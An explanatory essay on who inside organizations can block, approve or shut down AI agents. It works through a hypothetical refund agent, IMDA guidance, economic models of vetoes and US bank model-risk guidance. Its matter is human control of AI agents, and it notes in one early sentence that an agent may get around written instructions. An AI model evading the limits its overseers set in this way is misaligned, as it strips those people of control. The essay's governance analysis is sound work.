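# Who can veto the deployment of AI agents inside organizations

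## What a veto over an AI agent is, and who might hold it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as sending email or changing code, with little or no human input at each step. Deployment means putting an agent to work on an organization's real data and systems, as opposed to testing it. Someone holds a veto if they can block or end a deployment and the people who want it cannot simply overrule them. Many organizations have not settled who holds that power. Deloitte, the consulting firm, surveyed 662 senior technology leaders in the winter of 2025–26 and describes decision rights over AI as spread across business units, technology executives and governance councils. The person with the formal right to refuse may not be the one who decides in practice, and whether a veto prevents any losses is a separate question.

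### Six places to stop one agent

Suppose the sales department of a mid-sized online retailer wants an agent that reads customers' email, judges whether a complaint deserves a refund, and pays it. Clerks now take two days to do this. Before the holiday season, the head of sales wants to cut that to minutes.

The head of sales first needs finance to release the budget, a buyer in procurement to negotiate with the vendor, and a lawyer to read the contract. Any of them can hold the project up. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advises organizations to look for contract terms on security, performance and data protection and, where these are missing, to reconsider whether the deployment fits their tolerance for risk. All this assumes a purchase, but a vendor may add an agent to software the retailer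 already pays for, and some open-source agents cost nothing to license.

The developers who then build or configure the agent seldom have a formal right to refuse, but they decide what it can do. A developer who leaves out the payment tool, or caps it at $20, has blocked most of what sales asked for. IMDA prefers such limits to written instructions because an access control prevents the agent from calling a tool at all, while the agent may get around an instruction or lose track of it.

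The agent also needs accounts on the mail and payment systems. The chief information officer's staff usually run the mail system, finance often controls the payment system, and an identity team, which in many companies is under the head of security, issues the credentials. If any of them declines, the agent can do nothing useful, so a security team may hold a veto even if no policy grants it one. IMDA wants one central system to issue and track every agent's identity, with only the access the task needs. Its rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent more permissions than they have. This leaves a gap in the refund case, because a clerk who can already read the mailbox and pay refunds could pass both powers to an agent without breaking the rule. IMDA asks organizations to record such delegations, which is a weaker check than asking someone else to approve them.

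A gate is a point in a process that a project may not pass without someone's approval. Most people use the word to mean release, when the agent starts to handle real customers. The product's owner or a change committee usually controls this gate, sometimes after a security or risk review. The head of sales will strongly influence the release date.

After release, people can still refuse individual actions. IMDA lists payments and outgoing messages among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, and the refund agent both makes payments and sends messages. IMDA also describes an internal IT support agent at Dayos, an automation company that sorted its support tickets by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve.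 It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. At the retailer, the person approving refunds would probably be a sales supervisor who has a queue to clear and whose boss wanted the agent. IMDA warns that approvers who almost never reject anything, or who respond very quickly, may be rubber-stamping.

The last veto is shutdown, in which IT operations or the security team revokes the agent's credentials or takes it offline. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, 26% of organizations on average could revoke an agent's access in minutes, and 5% could not identify or stop a rogue AI at all. Stopping an agent also gets harder with time, because a company that has retired its old system has nothing to switch back to. Dayos retired its old ticketing system within 45 days.

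### The candidates

Several people at the retailer could claim the right to say no.

- The chief executive and the board decide which uses of agents the company permits, and can overrule everyone below them. They may never hear of one refund agent.
- The business unit head, here the head of sales, wants the agent, pays for it and gets the credit if it works.
- The chief information officer (CIO) runs the systems to which the agent must connect.
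- The chief information security officer (CISO) is in charge of information security. One CISO, writing in SecurityInfoWatch's *Why 62% of Organizations Still Cannot Scale AI Safely*, describes sitting between a chief executive who wants agents in every business unit by year-end and a board that dreads a breach.
- The chief AI officer holds a newer post. CISOs surveyed by two research and recruitment firms most often named that officer as accountable for AI governance only at the largest companies, as Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports; at smaller ones they more often named the CIO or themselves.
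- The risk function reviews and limits risks that others take, and does not earn the profits from them. The legal department often works alongside it.
- Developers choose the agent's tools and limits.
- An employee may simply switch an agent on, and may not think of this as a deployment at all.

### Owning, answering, advising, stopping

Suppose the refund agent pays out $400,000 on fraudulent complaints over a weekend. The money comes out of the sales department's results, so the head of sales is the risk owner, the person who answers for the losses an activity may cause. Someone else, most likely the CISO, may be accountable in the wider sense of having to explain the failure to the board, a regulator or a court. If a security analyst had warned in October that the agent had no limit on total payouts, that warning was only advice. To stop the agent, the analyst would have had to refuse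 it credentials or block its release, and may have had no right to do either.

Companies often treat these as the same thing. Erwin (2026), the CISO of the cloud company Fastly, complains in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* that one executive is held responsible for outcomes while other departments control the staff, budgets, systems and decisions. He has an obvious stake in the argument, but the refund case clearly shows the mismatch he describes.

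Written allocations of duties can cover the first three roles carefully and still leave out the fourth. In a case that IMDA published, PwC Singapore divided the work on a set of agents that draft internal reports. The owner of the use case confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it. A technology risk team assesses the risks and advises on controls, another team builds and maintains the system, and specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. None of the listed duties lets the technology risk team refuse deployment. That may be fine for a drafting tool, but IMDA's own illustration for organizations in general has the same gap. In it, cybersecurity teams set baseline guardrails and test the agent with simulated attacks, while executives and board members define which uses they permit.

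Someone who objects to a project and sees it go ahead anyway did not have a veto over it. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone entitled to make it, that the organization will take a known risk. An override is a decision by someone more senior to go ahead despite the objection of a security, safety or risk function. Whether the chief information security officer (CISO) has a veto depends on who may make these decisions. If the head of sales can accept the risk of the sales department's own agent, the CISO can only advise. If only the chief executive can accept it, the CISO can block sales but not the chief executive.

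IMDA tells "organisations" to determine whether the remaining risk is tolerable, without saying who should sign off. United States federal agencies do name someone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes their security standards, defines an *authorizing official* as someone with the authority to formally assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. Under the control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, these officials explicitly accept the risk, and they either oversee the system's budget or answer for the work it supports. They can also refuse, since NIST (2016) includes "denial of authorization" among the outcomes in its guidance for agencies. The same person therefore accepts the risk and can stop the system, but may also want it running.

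Someone with a clear right to refuse an agent may still have little control over whether it is deployed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Real authority depends on who has the information. A CISO with 40 requests waiting, who knows the refund agent only from the vendor's slides and the sales department's summary, will tend to approve what sales proposes. The paper lists overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and here the holiday deadline creates the urgency.

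### The three lines

Many large organizations describe their risk work as divided into three lines. The current version of this model, dated 8 July 2026, is one of the *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. Management, the first line, owns and manages risks and runs the controls. The second line, which includes the risk function, provides expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit, the third, independently checks the work of both. *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, by Marks, a longtime commentator on risk and audit, summarizes the new wording and lists no veto for the second line. Challenge can mean anything from asking a question in a meeting to the "effective challenge" that bank regulators expect, where the challengers have enough standing to get a model changed. Marks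 also points out that information security fits both the first and second lines, since security staff design and operate controls as well as challenging other people's. For example, a CISO's team that issues the refund agent's credentials and then reviews the agent's risks is partly reviewing its own work.

### What agents change

Some of this would apply to any new software, but agents add difficulties. The first is that they act with somebody's credentials. If the refund agent works through a clerk's account, the payment system records the refunds as the clerk's. IMDA notes that current access systems mostly assume one individual with fixed permissions, and work poorly when an agent serves several people or starts other agents.

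People who cannot program can also set up agents, so an agent no longer has to go through a developer who could stop its deployment. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, takes instructions through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack. Its makers launched it with limited security controls, and IMDA advises against installing it on a main work device that holds sensitive data.

An agent can change after someone has approved it. If the vendor replaces the underlying model or a colleague connects a new tool, an agent that handled refunds sensibly in March may handle them differently in June. IMDA recommends that organizations define in advance which changes reopen the review. At PwC Singapore, the team that built the report-drafting agents watches for model changes and manages the updates so that users do not have to. A veto that someone can use only at release does little about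 later changes, so whoever controls credentials and shutdown becomes more important.

### Where people think the power should sit

The most common view in corporate guidance is that the business owns the risk and decides. Deloitte wants a named business owner, technical owner and risk oversight owner for every significant use of AI, with the CISO defining security controls and escalation rules "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". It also wants a written map of who can approve a deployment and who can pause it, so someone outside the business could have the power to pause one. Marks, by contrast, regards the risk function as support for decisions that managers make. He objects to the idea that it sets policy, which he thinks management must approve. Leaving the decision to the business is attractive because the head of sales sees both the gain and the loss from the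 refund agent. The worry is that the gain arrives this quarter, while the loss may arrive later, when someone else is in charge.

A second camp wants security leaders to hold the veto. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) cites experts who argue that CISOs' authority must match their accountability, since companies may otherwise blame them for incidents they could not prevent. Ofir Stein, co-founder of the access-control vendor Apono, told SecurityBrief US that it is unrealistic to expect CISOs to "greenlight" broad autonomy for agents before mature identity and access controls exist. He assumes that CISOs give the approval, but he does not ask that their refusal bind the chief executive. Erwin sees the same mismatch between authority and accountability, but he would give responsibility to the teams that already control the systems,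 budgets and decisions. Either change would match accountability to authority, but only the CISO's veto would give anyone a new way to stop the refund agent.

Others would give the job to an executive whose main task is watching risk. Ryan Whelan of the consulting firm Accenture, interviewed in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), wants a single, fully empowered executive who has the board's backing and draws on the general counsel and the chief risk officer. He compares the role to a car's brakes and admits that whoever takes it may feel they are fighting uphill. Whelan only partly agrees with those who want an independent risk function to hold the veto, because he would accept the CISO in the role and cares more that one person has it than that the person is independent.

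Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues for letting teams decide within automatic limits. Its researchers interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations and concluded that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it, according to the summary in Markovic (2026), *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. They advise companies to set security limits outside the agent, start with human approval, and give the agent more freedom as it proves reliable, while keeping the option to restrict it again. AWS sells the computing on which such agents run and gains from faster deployment, but customers also complain about waiting times.

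A person still has to set the limits that a system enforces automatically. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong whose payroll agent IMDA describes, the human resources director issues a new authorization before each monthly run that limits the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. A similar arrangement would let the retailer's sales team run its refund agent without a meeting for every change. Whoever sets the limit would have the veto if they could set it to zero and the head of sales could not raise it.

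## What economic theory says about adding a veto

Anyone with a veto over AI agents will stop some harmful ones and some useful ones. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their model, reviewers make mistakes, and the organization's structure affects which mistakes go uncorrected. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, as when the online retailer's head of sales needs a yes from both the CIO and the CISO for the refund agent. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so the head of sales can go to the CIO after the CISO has refused, and the CISO has no veto.

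### The arithmetic of a second approval

Suppose two reviewers independently approve a given project with probability p each. If both must approve, the project passes with probability p². If either approval is enough, the project fails only when both refuse, which happens with probability (1 − p)², so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p).

In an invented example, each reviewer approves a sound AI agent with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.3. Eighty percent of the agents that teams propose are sound. Deploying a sound agent gains the company 1, and deploying a harmful one loses it L.

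| Rule | Sound agents passed | Harmful agents passed | Average gain per proposal, L = 1 | Average gain per proposal, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 81% | 9% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| One reviewer only | 90% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Either may approve | 99% | 51% | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Requiring both approvals gives an average gain of 0.8 × 0.81 − 0.2 × 0.09L, or 0.648 − 0.018L. Letting either reviewer approve gives 0.792 − 0.102L. The two are equal when L is 0.144/0.084, or about 1.71. If L is higher, the company should require both approvals. Otherwise, approval from either reviewer should be enough. Having a single reviewer gives 0.72 − 0.06L, which is halfway between the other two, so it is never better than both as long as reviews are free.

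If a sound refund agent is worth $100,000 and a harmful one pays out $400,000 to fraudsters, L is 4. Requiring both reviewers to approve then earns an average of $57,600 per proposal, compared with $38,400 if either can approve alone. An agent that drafts meeting notes probably has an L well below 1.71, so requiring a second approval for it would cost more than it saves.

The threshold also depends on the share of proposals that are sound. If 95% were sound, the second approval would be worthwhile only when L exceeded about 8.1, because most of the agents it stopped would be useful. If 80% are sound and L is above 36, even agents with two approvals lose money on average, so the company would need more reviewers or should refuse every agent.

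Reviews also take time. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost. Suppose each review costs the retailer 0.02, and the second reviewer looks only at proposals the first has not settled. A single reviewer is then best when L is between about 1.6 and 2.1.

All of this assumes that every proposal reaches the reviewers it should. If half the teams skip the second reviewer, the share of harmful agents that pass rises from 9% to 19.5%, the average of 9% and 30%. The result is worse if every harmful proposal skips the second reviewer while every sound one waits for approval. Then 30% of harmful agents pass and only 81% of sound ones do, so the company would be better off without the second reviewer. If employees on half the teams switched on agents without asking either reviewer, 54.5% of harmful agents would go into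 use.

A second reviewer who copies the first adds no protection. If the CISO signs whatever the CIO has signed, the probability of two approvals is p instead of p², and harmful agents pass 30% of the time. Waiting for the second signature has probably also delayed the decision.

### Why someone with a veto may not use it

The arithmetic takes the quality of each reviewer's judgment as given, but Aghion and Tirole explain how that quality can decline while the formal rules stay the same. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would choose at random. Both work to learn which projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks her favorite. If she fails, she accepts whatever the subordinate recommends, because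 she might replace it with something worse. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e, although the superior always keeps the formal right to decide.

A CISO with a veto is roughly in the superior's position for this one decision. Suppose the CISO has time to understand one proposal in five, so E is 0.2, and sales researches its proposals properly 80% of the time. Sales then gets its way in 64% of cases, and the CISO decides in 20%. In the remaining 16%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

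The superior can raise E by hiring more analysts, but the subordinate then puts less work into researching proposals, because that work is useful to the subordinate only if she does not overrule the result. In a simplified case where e is always 1 − E, raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers e from 0.8 to 0.4, and the share of cases in which nothing happens rises from 16% to 24%. If the subordinate's favorite project is worth 90% as much to the superior as her own favorite, her average result falls from 0.78 to 0.74 of the maximum, even before counting her extra work. More intervention helps her when the two sides' preferences differ more: if the subordinate's favorite is worth only half as much to her, her result rises from 0.52 to 0.68.

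Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with somewhat overloaded superiors, since a busy superior can credibly promise to leave subordinates alone. This seems doubtful for security reviews, because in the basic model the subordinate's favorite project never loses the superior money, while a bad refund agent can lose far more than a good one earns.

They discuss the harmful case in a footnote, and it matters for a CISO with a long queue. If one of the possible projects would cause a loss, a superior who knows nothing about them can still demand proof that the proposal is not that one, and refuse until she gets it. The proof has to be something she can verify. She can check the payment system's cap on refunds in minutes, but the vendor's assurance that the agent is safe proves little. An overloaded CISO can therefore keep some real authority by refusing until the team provides such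 proof. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly requires that a human approver be able to inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation.

A veto can also reduce how much its holder is told. In the model, subordinates whose interests differ sharply from their superior's do better by withholding information, because it would help her overrule them, while those whose interests are close to hers may tell her more than they would if they made the decision themselves. A security team that refuses most requests may therefore be told less about later ones.

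A superior has less time to investigate an urgent proposal, so a team with a weak case has a reason to submit it late. Aghion and Tirole point out that the superior could treat lateness as a warning sign and scrutinize the proposal more closely.

The retailer also has several people who can stop the agent, a case Aghion and Tirole treat only briefly. If they all want the same thing, each may leave the checking to the others. If they want different things, a refusal becomes more likely and each may have more reason to investigate. But under more collegial arrangements, the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

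*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system can also gain real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the formal sign-off. A CISO who worked through 40 requests by reading an AI tool's summaries would risk giving the tool that authority.

### Separating proposals from approvals

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) addresses who should have a veto. It divides a decision into four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation, and monitoring of the results, which includes setting rewards. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation *decision management*, and ratification and monitoring *decision control*. They hypothesize that where decision managers do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organizations that survive give decision control to other people.

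The head of sales at the retailer fits this description. They answer for the refund agent's losses and may lose a bonus or even their job, but shareholders bear most of the $400,000. On Fama and Jensen's account, someone else should approve the agent and measure its performance. But a shopkeeper who installs the same agent with their own money knows the business and bears the loss, so a separate approver would mostly add cost.

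This supports giving someone outside sales a veto, but not necessarily the security team. In Fama and Jensen's hierarchies, higher managers ratify what lower ones propose, with a board of directors at the top, so the chief operating officer would be as suitable as the CISO. Fama and Jensen also argue that control should sit with the people who have the relevant knowledge when that knowledge is hard to pass on. For an agent with access to the payment system, that could well be a security engineer, but the engineer should not approve controls they built.

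Decision control includes monitoring, which is easy to overlook. Someone who can block the agent at release but sees no results afterwards and has no say in the sales team's bonuses has only part of that control. Fama and Jensen also stress that colleagues learn things about each other at work that senior managers would not otherwise know. A clerk who notices odd refunds on a Saturday may be a better monitor than anyone on the approval form, if they have someone to tell.

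The evidence behind the hypothesis is fairly indirect. Fama and Jensen compare large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, and note that all of them use boards and layers of approval. They take the survival of these arrangements as evidence of efficiency. They do not measure whether companies with more separation lose less money, and some arrangements may survive because the law requires them.

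### Giving two people opposite tasks

A reviewer outside sales still needs an incentive to search thoroughly. Suppose the retailer already runs the refund agent as a small pilot and can extend it, end it, or leave it as it is. The retailer asks one analyst to look for evidence for and against the agent. It cannot easily judge how well the analyst searched, so it ties the analyst's reward to the decision that follows.

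*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows why rewarding one analyst to look for evidence on both sides works badly. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarizes the argument, evidence for and evidence against cancel each other out. If the analyst finds both, the pilot continues unchanged, just as if the analyst had found nothing. Suppose each search succeeds with probability 0.6 and the analyst is paid only if the decision changes. Searching one side gives the analyst a 60% chance of being paid. Searching the other side as well lowers this to 48%, the chance that exactly one search succeeds, so the analyst does better to stop after the first. Paying for an unchanged decision too does not help much, since the analyst could collect that money without searching.

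The solution is to hire two people to search for evidence on opposite sides. One earns a reward if the company extends the agent, and the other if it ends the pilot. Each is paid when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. If a search takes $1,000 worth of effort, a reward of about $4,170 just makes it worthwhile. Courts use a version of this with prosecutors and defense lawyers. Beniers and colleagues cite government budgets, where spending ministries argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

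Security teams usually review an agent after the business has made its case, as the finance ministry does. In the model of Beniers and colleagues, this order lets the company avoid overpaying the second side, because it sets that side's reward after learning what the first side found. But decisions take longer or, if time is short, each side searches less.

Because neither advocate makes the final decision, the argument supports paying a security team to find faults but gives no reason to let that team have the last word. A CISO who is judged only by breaches and holds a veto will probably reject too many agents. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance of approving a sound agent could fall well below 0.9. A head of sales judged only by this quarter's revenue will probably approve too many. The decision would have to go to someone who answers for both security and revenue, and at many companies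 only the chief executive does.

Beniers and colleagues also assume that advocates cannot hide evidence. In practice, sales may not mention that the agent failed a test in August, and security may not mention how many breaches the old manual process caused. *Behavioural feasible set* describes letting the losing side appeal as a check on selective evidence. An appeal would help when the other side knows what evidence to ask for.

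### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

None of these models was designed for AI agents, and three of their simplifications matter for the refund agent. One is that reviewers' errors are independent, which the calculation of p² requires. If the CIO and the CISO both rely on the vendor's slides, they will tend to miss the same fault even if they never speak to each other. The same may happen when companies use AI models as reviewers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyzes 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four approve-or-reject tasks, one of which was to judge whether a program was correct. It estimates how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means identical judgments. The average was about 0.6 for openly available models from different families, and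 the median was 1.00 for repeated samples from a single model.

If the correlation in the earlier example were 0.6, requiring two approvals would let through about 17% of harmful agents instead of 9%, and about 84% of sound ones instead of 81%. The second reviewer would still be useful, and the loss at which requiring both approvals becomes worthwhile would rise only from 1.71 to about 1.9. With a correlation of 1, two reviewers would be no different from one. Li and Hai did not test people, so their figure is at best a guide to how much two managers' errors overlap.

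Shared errors and copying need different remedies. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) separates them in a proposed simulation study where reviewers judge either blind or after seeing each other's answers. Blind review prevents copying, so the CISO should write down a view before seeing the CIO's. But if both have read the same misleading slides, they need different evidence, such as a test in which someone tries to trick the agent into paying a false claim.

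The models also require a value for L, but a rough range is often enough. If the retailer knows only that L is between 2 and 5, it should require both approvals rather than one, whatever the exact value. A range from 0.5 to 50, like that of an agent with no limit on total payouts, is too wide to help. A developer could solve this for less than the cost of a second reviewer by capping total payouts. If the cap limits the worst loss to $50,000, L falls to 0.5 and the second approval is no longer worth its cost. Li and Hai's results also suggest that an accurate L matters a lot. When they chose the number of required approvals according to the cost of each kind of error, the loss on new cases fell from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for shared errors as well reduced it only slightly more, to 50.77.

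People may also disagree about whose losses count. The head of sales may leave out damage to other departments, and the company may leave out harm to customers whose data leaks. Each could calculate correctly and still arrive at a different rule.

Finally, the Sah–Stiglitz model has only one decision point, but agents can change after release. If each sound agent had a 2% chance of becoming harmful every month, over a fifth would turn harmful within a year.

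Aghion and Tirole's *contingent delegation* fits this better. The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior can stop the project later at a cost, which she does only when the loss she avoids is larger. If shutting down the refund agent would mean spending $150,000 to bring back clerks, the retailer would tolerate any smaller loss. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates, instead of fixing it in advance. This would probably work well for frequent small errors, but months of correct $30 refunds provide much less evidence about a rare, organized fraud.

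### Predictions that evidence can check

A veto that binds should reduce both losses and the number of good projects that go ahead. Testing this requires knowing how the refused projects would have turned out, which companies rarely know for AI agents. Researchers have found it easier to test in finance, where a share that a fund declined to buy still has a price a year later. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that Csaszar tested Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on mutual funds in 2012. Berg's study of mortgages examines a risk manager's veto at a bank.

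Counting how often two reviewers agree is a poor substitute for checking whether they are right. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 research papers. Unless the reviewers err independently, the pattern of nominations is equally consistent with all of the nominated papers being acceptable and with none being acceptable. One remedy in the paper is to have human experts check a sample of the 800 papers that were not nominated. A company could do something similar by running a few refused agents on test data and re-examining a few approved ones.

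Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority. Researchers can use questionnaires, look at whom the decisions benefit, find out whom people in the organization try to win over, or count how often superiors overrule subordinates. The count can understate superiors' authority, because subordinates may not propose what they expect to be rejected. A CISO who refuses nothing may be rubber-stamping, or may be so effective that teams fix their agents before asking. Records of timing could help distinguish the two. If the CISO is rubber-stamping because of overload, approvals should become quicker and refusals rarer when the queue is long or a deadline is close. If teams are fixing problems in advance, their proposals should already include limits and test results when they arrive.

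Fama and Jensen's hypothesis implies that separate approvers should be more common in companies with outside shareholders than in small firms run by their owners. Finding more of them in large companies would not confirm the hypothesis, since large companies have more of every kind of staff.

The models also suggest that a stricter or slower approval process will lead some teams to bypass it. If so, the use of unapproved agents should rise after a company adds a second approval, and rise most where the wait is longest. This would be easier to test by following the same company before and after the change than by comparing companies, since a company may tighten its approval process because employees were already ignoring it.

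## What regulators' texts say about who may stop a system

Bank regulators set out who may stop a piece of software long before AI agents existed. Large banks rely on quantitative models to decide who gets a loan or to estimate how much a trading desk could lose in a day, and a faulty model can lose money for months before anyone notices. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on model risk management, the practice of listing, testing, approving and limiting the models a bank relies on. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes.

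On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it. The new text no longer gives any particular staff the power to restrict a model, and it does not cover AI agents.

### The power to restrict a model

A bank's card division might want its own agent to decide which disputed fees to refund. A statistical model estimates the likelihood that each complaint is genuine, and the agent reads the complaint and the score before issuing any refund. The scoring method clearly counts as a model under the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its copy of the 2011 text, which defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agent as a whole is harder to classify because its output is a payment rather than an estimate. Under a footnote, more qualitative tools fall outside the guidance, but banks should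 still control them rigorously.

The head of cards would own the risk. Business units are generally responsible for the model risk their strategies create, and a model's owner is ultimately accountable for its use and performance. The owner must also get the model validated, report changes to it and give validators the information they need.

Validators check whether a model works. They should generally neither build nor use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They examine the design, monitor the model in use and compare its estimates with later outcomes. The FDIC text gives them explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings to more senior people, but this falls short of a veto. The security analyst who warned about unlimited payouts could have done both, and the retailer could still have released the agent.

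The agencies say that if validation reveals significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use it until the deficiencies are fixed, or should use it only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. The agencies do not specify who rejects it, but they say that control staff, who measure and limit the risks that business units take, "should have the authority to restrict the use of models".

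This is the closest the guidance comes to a veto. If control staff barred the scoring model from any fee above $50, the head of cards could not simply lift the limit. Senior management, including the chief executive, probably could, because it runs the framework on the board's behalf and the guidance has no rule on appeals.

Control staff can also let a model into use early by granting a temporary exception to the usual validation, subject to checks such as a deadline for finishing the work. Their power continues after release, because the bank should review each model at least once a year and validate material changes before they take effect. The bank should also validate its own use of models it buys. If the card division's vendor replaced the scoring model in June, the validators would get to review the replacement.

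### When a challenge is effective

The authority to restrict a model is of little use to someone who cannot tell a good model from a bad one, so the 2011 guidance is based on a broader idea, *effective challenge*. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on three conditions.

- **Incentives.** Reviewers challenge harder when they are separate from the developers, and when pay and corporate culture reward them for it. A validator whose bonus rises with the card division's profits fails this condition.
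- **Competence.** Reviewers need the technical skill to criticize the model, and should know the business that uses it. A statistician who has never handled a fee dispute may miss the obvious ways to cheat.
- **Influence.** Someone has to act on what reviewers find. Influence comes from explicit authority, from stature within the bank and from the support of senior people.

Thus one of the three conditions can come from three sources, and formal authority is only one of them. The conditions also match the economic models fairly well. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, competence raises the superior's chance of learning which projects are good. The concern with incentives is close to Dewatripont and Tirole's reason for paying people to search for faults.

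The agencies were more skeptical of challenge from a model's users. Users know the business, but they seldom object to results that favor them and may take good results as a sign that the model is safe. A scoring model that rejects genuine complaints would save the card division money, so the head of cards would have little reason to question it, and the customers who would notice are not part of the review.

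The guidance also judges reviewers' influence by whether there is a pattern of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. Separate reporting lines can support independence, but the guidance judges it by "actions and outcomes", so an organization chart alone would be weak evidence. However, counting changed models can understate reviewers' influence, just as counting refusals can understate a CISO's, because developers who expect a tough review may fix their models first.

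### What the agencies removed in 2026

The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly with it. It is shorter, and "sound practice involves" now stands in many places where the old text had "should". The main differences for anyone who wants to stop a model are these:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
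|---|---|---|
| Who owns model risk | Business units | The bank decides who is responsible for each activity |
| Who can restrict a model | Control staff | No one named |
| A model with severe faults | The bank should reject it | The bank generally considers adjusting or rebuilding it |
| Use before validation | When validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data | Also for an urgent business need |
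| Board and senior management | A list of duties | No list of duties |
| Reviewers' pay | Should support critical review | Not mentioned |
| Size of bank mainly concerned | Over $1 billion in assets (FDIC's version) | Over $30 billion in assets |

Effective challenge remains, with somewhat different conditions. Reviewers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence "to effect any change". A validator could argue that "any change" includes switching the model off. The head of cards could reply that a respected adviser also effects changes, so the bank need not give the validator a veto. Both readings seem possible, whereas the 2011 sentence on control staff settled the point.

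The agencies still list limits on use among the controls a bank might apply, and they mention problems that arise before or after "a model is approved for use". So they assume that somebody approves models, but they let each bank decide who.

In its passage on organizational structure, the new Federal Reserve text makes the quality of validation depend on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the bank. This is a smaller change than it looks, because the 2011 guidance already called independence a means and not an end. But the 2011 guidance also set a default that validators should generally not be the people responsible for building or using the model. The new text has no such default, though it does mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. A bank could more easily put the validators inside the card division and defend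 the choice by the quality of their work, which might even improve because they would know the business better. Fama and Jensen would object that the people proposing the model and the people approving it then answer to the same boss.

The exception for urgent needs may matter more in practice. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff could grant a temporary exception. Under the 2026 guidance, the bank should pay more attention to the unvalidated model's limitations, inform the relevant people and choose suitable controls, but no particular person has to agree that the need is urgent. If the head of cards decides, a holiday deadline would probably count as urgent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, urgency shifts real authority to subordinates, and here the written rules include that shift.

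The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, confirms that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Under a footnote, regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of models. The 2011 text was also only guidance, but an opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. According to the article, supervisors fully expected banks to follow it, whatever its label. It is now much harder for a validator to tell the head of the card business that examiners would object, as validators could for years. That warning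 probably carried more weight in an argument than the validator's own job description.

The agencies justified the change by citing fifteen years of experience and industry feedback, and argued that practices suited to one bank may be wrong for another. The American Banker article accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly and slowed thoughtful use of them, but objects that the agencies did not replace it. The deletion does not by itself take power away from control staff. A bank whose policy lets them restrict models can keep that policy, and many banks presumably will, at least until a business head challenges it.

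### AI agents fall outside the guidance

A footnote to the 2026 text excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The main text also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In the card division, the statistical score is still a model, so validators would review it. The agent that reads the score and pays out the money is not covered, whether it runs on a language model or on simple rules, so the validators may have no say over the payments.

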